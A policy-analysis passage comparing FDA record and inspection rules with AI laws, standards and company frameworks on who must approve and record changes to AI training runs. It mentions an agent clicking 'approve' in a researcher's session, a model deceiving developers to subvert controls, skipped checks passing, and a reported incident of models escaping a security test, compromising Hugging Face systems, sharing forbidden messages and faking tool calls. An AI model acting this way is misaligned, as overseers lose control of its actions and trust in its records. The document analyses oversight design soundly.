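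That comparison can't separate the effect of notice from other differences between the sites. It also conflicts with the FDA's own figures for medicines in fiscal 2025, when 21.6% of U.S. inspections called for official action, against 17.9% in India and 8.0% in China. The announcement also covered food and other medical products, which may explain the conflict.

Congress gave the FDA $10 million and told it to evaluate the differences between announced and unannounced foreign inspections, according to Pharmaceutical Processing World's *FDA ordered to ramp up unannounced foreign inspections*. The agency planned a statistically rigorous comparison, as the Pink Sheet's *US FDA Takes A Scientific Look At Hot-Button Issue* reported. The first phase began in India in March 2022, and the FDA gave GAO an evaluation of it in April 2023. There appear to be no published figures comparing the results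 of the two kinds of inspection.

A convincing trial comparing announced and surprise visits would be large. If announced visits led to official action 18% of the time and surprise visits 27%, the FDA would need about 330 visits of each kind, assigned at random, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. That is about 660 visits in total, more than the 546 foreign drug inspections the FDA made in fiscal 2025.

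There is better evidence on how often inspectors visit. Emily Cuddy, an economist at Duke University, and her colleagues studied drug inspections from 2012 to 2022 and found that compliance tended to be worse the longer a site had gone without an inspection, according to The FDA Group's *New Study Finds FDA’s Inspection Pause May Have Compromised Drug Quality*. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reports that 14% of domestic inspections and 9% of foreign ones resulted in a call for official action in 2019, and that both figures had doubled by 2021. But the FDA had also changed how it chose sites during the pandemic, and the researchers thought this might explain the increase.

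The FDA listed 5,953 manufacturing sites at the end of fiscal 2025 and made 1,248 inspections that year. At that rate, it would inspect each site about once every five years if it spread its visits evenly. It visits riskier sites more often, so the others go longer between inspections. An AI company's staff, software and models could all change several times in five years.

### What the number of letters can show

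The FDA issued 303 warning letters about drugs and biological products in fiscal 2025, up from 190 the year before, according to Hartmann and Oestreich. Most came from reviews of websites and advertising or from records requests. Hartmann and Oestreich analysed 135 that followed inspections, including 16 about clinical trials, and left out one about a medical device. The comparable figure for fiscal 2022 was 74. For the calendar year 2025, the FDA's *Office of Compliance 2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists 314 letters, more than 125 of them to drug manufacturers, and 76 firms newly placed on GMP-related import alerts.

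These totals don't measure how many records were falsified. A letter about manufacturing may concern dirty equipment or a missing test, and one letter can cover many false entries. The totals also depend on how many inspections the FDA conducts. According to RAPS, the agency said that drug factories received more inspection-based letters in fiscal 2024 because it conducted more inspections.

Even a complete count of the falsification inspectors found wouldn't show how much they missed. Ten cases could mean that 20 factories falsified records and inspectors caught half of them, or that 100 did and inspectors caught a tenth.

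A regulator could estimate how many factories falsify records by sending two teams to the same factories without telling either what the other had found. Suppose the first team finds falsification at ten factories and the second at eight, with four in common. The first team therefore found half of the second team's cases. If it also found half of all cases, the total would be about 20, six more than the two teams found between them. This estimate assumes that every case is equally easy to find. If both teams searched the files and neither questioned the microbiologist, they would miss cases like Jaloma's, and the true total would be higher than the estimate.

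## What AI laws, standards and companies require of approval records

An inspector can trace an approval back to its original files only if the company had to obtain the approval and keep a record of it. In a drug factory, the predicate rules create that duty. No current AI law requires a company to record who approved a change to a training run, though several require something similar for other decisions. Six questions taken from the drug rules help to compare them:

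- Must a named person approve the step?
- Must the record fix the time of the approval?
- Must it fix the exact content that the person approved?
- Must the log be complete?
- How long must the company keep it?
- Who outside the company may inspect it?

### Two people for every match

The EU's AI Act has one rule that closely resembles the double-checking of a step in a drug factory. It covers remote biometric identification, which identifies people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in camera footage with a database of photographs. *Article 14*, on human oversight, bars an organisation using such a system from acting on a match unless at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

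The Act's rule on logs, the European Commission's *Article 12*, requires these systems to be able to record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to the match and who the verifiers were. This is most of an approval record, but the rule does not require the time of the verification or the verifiers' signatures. If the system ran from 08:00 to 18:00, the log would not have to show whether the second person checked a match before or after the police stopped someone.

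EU or national law can also waive the two-person check as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, which are among the uses where a mistaken match could do the most harm.

Other high-risk systems face looser requirements. They must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)", including events that help to identify risks or substantial modifications. Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system while it is in use, which includes understanding its limits, staying alert to automation bias, overriding its output and stopping it. An overseer who watches a decision go through and does nothing may meet all these requirements. Doing nothing would not meet the Beijing limit, which requires explicit approval.

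The Act classes a system as high-risk mainly by its use. Annex III lists uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and Annex I covers regulated products such as medical devices. These duties were due to start in August 2026 for Annex III and August 2027 for Annex I. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation 2026/1744, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

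An AI agent that helps to train other models is on neither list. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) points out that the articles govern a high-risk system in operation and do not automatically govern a development tool used to make another product. If an agent helped to build a recruitment system, the recruitment system would need logs, but the agent's work on it might not.

The retention period is also short. The European Union's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, with a minimum of six months. In the training-change example, the inspector reads the approval six months after the researcher gave it. A company that kept its logs for only the minimum could lawfully have deleted them by then. A US drug maker must generally keep a batch's production records until a year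 after the batch expires, often several years.

### Whether the AI Act reaches a training run

If the company in the training-change example had staff using the agent in a Paris office, the Act might treat the agent, the training run and the finished successor model differently.

The run is the clearest case of work the Act may not cover. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a system or model before it goes on the market or into service. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reads this as covering experiments, the initial training of a base model and the later training that improves it. On that reading, the Act does not apply to the decision at 09:40 or its record. The exclusion would work much like the research exemption in American drug inspections.

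The agent is harder to classify because it is already in use. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) calls it an open question whether the Act covers AI that a company uses only internally. The best textual argument that it does is that the Act defines "putting into service" to include supplying a system "for own use in the Union". Another argument is that the Act covers systems whose output is used in the Union, even if the provider is elsewhere.

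However, Article 2(6) exempts systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. An agent that only ran training experiments might qualify, but one that also drafted contracts for the legal department probably would not, because research would no longer be its sole purpose. Pistillo reconciles the provisions by treating internal use as covered unless the research exemption applies, and development before any internal use as not covered.

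Even if that reading prevailed, Articles 12 and 14 would not require a signed approval, and they would apply only if the agent were high-risk. The successor model could come under separate duties for the most advanced general-purpose models, and those duties relate more closely to the decisions a laboratory makes during training.

### The European code of practice

Companies can use the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they meet those duties, though signing it does not conclusively prove compliance with the Act. A group of independent experts, whose chairs included Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, wrote its safety chapter. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code in 2025, and Meta declined.

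Under the code, a company promises to "only proceed with the development", release or use of a model if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. Including development means the promise covers decisions made before release, but each decision is about the whole model, not individual changes to it. A company could decide in March that the risks of continuing were acceptable, and its agents could make hundreds of changes before it decided again.

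The company must tell the European Commission's AI Office how it decided to proceed and whether outsiders had any input, but it doesn't have to identify the person who decided. The code treats a safety framework or model report as "confirmed" once it has received "required approvals under the applicable governance procedures", and the company writes those procedures. If they allowed a committee to approve a report by not replying to an email, the report would apparently be confirmed.

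The code is stronger on the separation of roles. A company can satisfy the code's rule on responsibilities by giving the job of monitoring systemic risk to a senior executive who does not also run research or product development. The board must oversee the resources for that work, including computing power. The executive's independence is similar to that of a drug company's quality unit, but the executive does not have to approve or reject individual changes.

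The company must keep detailed documentation of the model's design, evaluations and safety measures for at least ten years after release, and records of serious incidents for at least five. It must also "keep track of" its key decisions on systemic risk, but this duty appears after the ten-year rule in the text and has no period of its own, so it is less clear how long those records must be kept. The company need not store these records in one place and may compile them when the AI Office asks.

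Compiling a file later is harmless if every item dates from the time of the decision. A drug inspector would want to know whether anyone wrote any of the items after the decision. The drafters justified keeping records before any serious incident by warning that the relevant information may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a company learns of one. The same reasoning applies to approvals, since nobody knows at the time which ones will matter later.

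The AI Office must receive the model report by the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later if the company sends an interim report. But a company can use a model internally long before releasing it. Pistillo notes that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before its public release. A model used this way could help train its successor before the AI Office had received any report on it. If the company never released the model, the report might never come due.

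The report must describe how the company has used the model to develop other models, and how it plans to use AI in further development over the next six months. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks. These samples let a reader check part of the evidence without relying entirely on the company's summary. No similar rule requires the company to supply a random sample of its approvals.

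### California and New York

California's SB 53 is clearer than the EU Act about AI that stays inside the company. It requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from the "internal use" of their frontier models. Pistillo contrasts this wording with the EU Act, which does not mention internal use. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine*, an analysis of what boards owe their shareholders when AI improves itself, treats self-improvement experiments as internal use under SB 53.

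The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model gets around internal oversight. They must also periodically send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of internal use. Reportable "critical safety incidents" include a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. An agent clicking "approve" in the researcher's session might count as such an incident if the consequences were serious enough.

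Ordinarily, though, SB 53 would produce no record of the 09:40 approval. The company might report that it had assessed the risks of letting agents propose training changes and found them manageable, but the state would not learn who approved change 4471, or whether anyone did. Companies may redact what they publish in order to protect trade secrets and security, but they must keep the redacted material for five years. The law does not require a signed record of each decision, and it gives no agency a general right to inspect laboratories for such records.

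New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, similarly relies on published safety plans and on reports of serious incidents, which are due within 72 hours. It does not require a named person to approve individual training changes either.

### What the companies promise

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework that ties stronger safeguards to what its models can do. The 2025 versions that Pistillo compares all included AI research among the abilities to watch. OpenAI's category covers a system's ability to speed up AI research, including "to increase the system's own capability". One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Google DeepMind has one threshold for substantially speeding up AI research and another for fully automating any team at Google focused on improving AI.

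The 2025 frameworks also identified who would decide. Anthropic gave the decision to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer. OpenAI gave it to the chief executive or someone the chief executive designated, on the advice of an internal safety group. Google DeepMind relied on internal review bodies.

Naming the decision-maker improves on the EU code. But the people named decide whether a model has reached a threshold, whether its safeguards are adequate and whether the company may release it. A chief executive's signature on such a decision would be like a Qualified Person's certificate for a batch with no signed records of the steps that produced it. If the agent changed the training data, an inspector could not tell from the framework whose approval to look for.

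The records companies promise are mostly capability assessments and safety reports, which they publish in full or in summary. Company boards help oversee the process, and outside evaluators test some of the models.

In an interview that Pistillo cites, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, called the decision to let AI systems train themselves "the ultimate risk". A company could also make such a decision gradually, by letting its agents make one more type of change at a time without asking. Unless someone has to sign each extension of the agents' permissions, there may be no record of when the company made the decision.

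### Draft standards and a proposed format

The most specific rule on approvals is in AIMS, a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. AIMS covers how AI agents prove their identity and obtain permissions. Zhao quotes its rule that confirmations in an agent's interface "do not by themselves constitute authorization". A valid permission has to come from a separate authorisation server, as in the email example. AIMS also requires audit records to be tamper-evident.

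AIMS would catch the agent's click in the approval page if the company required a server's permission for each change, but it leaves that policy to the company. Its seven minimum audit fields include the requested action but not the details that determine its effect. The log could record that an agent sent an email without naming the recipient, or record "start run" for a training run without the configuration file. A separate guide from OWASP, a group that publishes security advice for software developers, recommends logging such details.

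An internet draft is also unfinished and creates no legal duty. A third draft, AI 300-1 from the US standards agency NIST, covers documenting datasets and models. It leaves whole AI systems, where approval software would belong, to future work.

Kainan and Hershman, who work for the software company JFrog, propose a fuller record of how AI agents produce code. When the agents finish a piece of work, a program outside their control would sign a statement that includes the hash of the resulting commit. Companies would store the statement in a registry, a kind of product that JFrog sells, and a check would block code from being merged or released without it.

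The mandatory fields include an accountable owner, the start and end of the work, and the result. The field for human reviewers is optional. In the example of a developer working with an agent, the work runs from 08:51:02 to 09:10:44, and the program creates the statement 18 seconds later. Ada is both the owner and the reviewer. The record has no separate time for her review. It also has no signature from her, because the program signs for the whole process.

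In another example, a review agent examines a code change and records the result "APPROVED" without any human involvement. The owner is given as a group address for the team that runs the agents. Part 11 would not accept that address as a signature because several people share it.

Kainan and Hershman do not report using their design in operation, and they acknowledge its limits. The signed statement can omit sessions that never reached the collector, the program that gathers the agents' logs, and the format does not prevent deletion. They also found that when a company requires a check before a merge, GitHub, a widely used service for storing code, accepts a "skipped" result as a pass. A launch lock built the same way could let an unapproved run through whenever the check was skipped.

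### The rules side by side

The table compares the main texts with Part 11 and its predicate rules.

| Question | Part 11 and predicate rules | AI Act, Articles 12, 14 and 19 | EU code of practice | SB 53 | Agentic process evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named approver? | Yes, for listed steps | Two verifiers, only for remote biometric identification | No, company procedures decide | No | Owner required, human reviewer optional |
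| Time fixed? | Date and time of signing | Start and end of use, only for remote biometric identification | Date of each update to a framework or report | No | Start and end of the work, but not of the review |
| Exact content fixed? | Signature linked to its record, no hash required | Input behind a match, only for remote biometric identification | Model versions described, not tied to a signature | No | Hash of the finished commit |
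| Complete log? | Audit trail, though the FDA relaxed Part 11's own requirement | Automatic logs of relevant events | Key decisions, which the company may compile on request | No | Only sessions that the collector received |
| Kept how long? | As long as the underlying record | At least six months | Ten years for model documentation, five for incidents | Five years for redacted material | No set period |
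| Who may inspect? | The FDA | National authorities or the AI Office | The AI Office, through reports and requests | State receives summaries and incident reports | Whoever the company admits |
| Does it reach a training change? | Not applicable | Probably not | Only through the decision to continue with the model | Only through the risks of internal use | Yes, if the company chooses to use it |

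The last row matters more than the number of favourable answers above it. Extending the EU's two-verifier rule to training changes would improve the record of the 09:40 approval more than better logs for recruitment software would. The verifiers would still need to sign the exact files, and the law would have to require that the time of each signature be recorded.

### Europe's new inspection powers

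The European Union has given the AI Office powers similar to a drug inspector's. Under the 2026 amendments, its officials may enter business premises in the Union, examine and copy data in any form, question staff and record the answers, and seal premises or records for as long as the inspection requires. They can also order a company to keep documents the officials need. If a company obstructs them, they can call on national authorities for help, including the police.

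Unlike the FDA, the AI Office can compel correct and complete answers by imposing a daily penalty of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover. An order to keep records would also help against a company that routinely deletes its scheduler logs, but only for logs that still exist when the order arrives.

The powers have limits that matter for training records. They cover AI systems built on a general-purpose model by the same company, with several exceptions, and systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. Other provisions govern supervision of the models themselves. On-site inspections apply only to premises in the Union, so if the training computers and the approval system are in Texas, an official inspecting an office in Paris may find few of the records there. Some national laws also require a judge's permission before an inspection.

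The larger obstacle is that the AI Office inspects for breaches of the Act. If the Act excludes training before release, backdating the approval of a training change may not be a breach, so officials might be able to copy the record but have no rule to check it against.

### The dispute over outside inspection

The first argument for inspecting AI laboratories is that a company's own evidence is weak. Zhao proved that a log written by the audited party is not enough to show that the log is complete. An incident in July 2026 gave a practical reason to distrust records that agents can influence. Kainan and Hershman describe how OpenAI models escaped an isolated internal security test and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An independent review found about 1,200 agents exchanging messages they were not supposed to share, and faked tool calls in roughly 7% of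 the transcripts it examined.

That review also shows that outsiders can learn useful things from a laboratory's internal transcripts. But it followed an incident that had already become serious. An inspectorate would examine records from ordinary weeks, when the company has less reason to invite outside review.

Stanford Law School contends that a company which builds self-improving AI without adequate monitoring is "making a rational economic decision to forgo a costly function". If so, advice and voluntary standards will have limited effect because the company saves money by ignoring them, but the threat of an inspection makes ignoring them less attractive.

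The same analysis proposes pressure from the board as a different remedy. Under Delaware law, where many American companies are incorporated, directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings serious risks to their attention. For self-improving AI, the analysis recommends a human approval gate for sensitive actions, a restricted environment for the AI, and logs that nobody can alter. It also warns against letting models deploy their own code changes without dual control.

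Board oversight avoids sending secrets to a regulator, but it is a weak substitute for inspection. Shareholders who sue must show bad faith, and a bad system alone is not enough. Courts dismissed such a claim over the 2020 hack of the software company SolarWinds, and no court has yet held that the safety of self-improving AI is central enough to trigger the strictest version of the board's duty of oversight. A lawsuit also comes after the damage, when the court would have to determine who approved the change from records that an inspector could have tested years earlier.

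The most obvious objection concerns trade secrets. Training data and methods are among an AI company's most valuable assets, and officials who copy files could leak them or later work for a competitor. Lawmakers have mostly accepted this as a reason to limit publication. SB 53 allows companies to redact public documents, and the EU code lets them remove sensitive commercial information from public summaries. Under the code, however, the AI Office still receives the full report, except where national security law requires redactions. The European Union also restricts how the AI Office may use information from its inspections, and protects business secrets when a company under investigation asks to see the file.

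An inspector could also do much of the work without learning the company's secrets. To check that a named person approved the files that ran, the inspector needs the signature, the time and two matching hashes. But to find out whether the approver understood the change, the inspector would have to read the evaluation report and perhaps some of the data. A company could allow that on its own premises, on a computer that prevents anything from being copied out.

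A government office that held copies of training methods or model files would become a target for spies, and its defences might be weaker than the company's. The EU code requires companies to protect their models from both outsiders and insiders, and it counts AI models as possible insiders. Copies held by an inspectorate would fall outside those protections. The best answer is to copy as little as possible, although this rules out some of the retesting that a drug inspector can order.

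Cost and the shortage of experts are harder to answer. Stanford Law School cites a NIST report on monitoring AI after deployment, which found that thorough monitoring is expensive, takes a lot of computing power and requires people who are difficult to hire. The report is about companies monitoring their own systems, so it is only indirect evidence about inspectors, but it suggests that a regulator would compete with the companies it inspects for the same few experts.

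Inspections need not require many people. Suppose there are 12 leading developers, and a team of five spends two weeks at each one four times a year. The visits would take 480 inspector-weeks a year, or about 11 people working 44 weeks each, before counting preparation, reports and investigations. It may be harder to find 11 people who can recognise a suspicious training change and will accept a government salary than to fund their positions.

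The EU has begun to address both problems. The AI Office may appoint outside experts and auditors, and it can recover its supervision costs from companies that don't comply. Outside experts could have conflicts of interest, because the people who know most about training large models have usually worked for a company that trains them.

The last objection is speed. Kainan and Hershman want software to check agents' work against company policy and call on a human only when needed, reflecting a common industry view that people are too slow to review everything. A regulator that had to approve the 10:00 run in advance would delay it, but an inspectorate that examined the records afterwards would not. Under the 2026 amendments, the AI Office has up to four months just to tell a national authority whether it will act on a suspected breach, and a laboratory's agents could make thousands of changes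 in that time.
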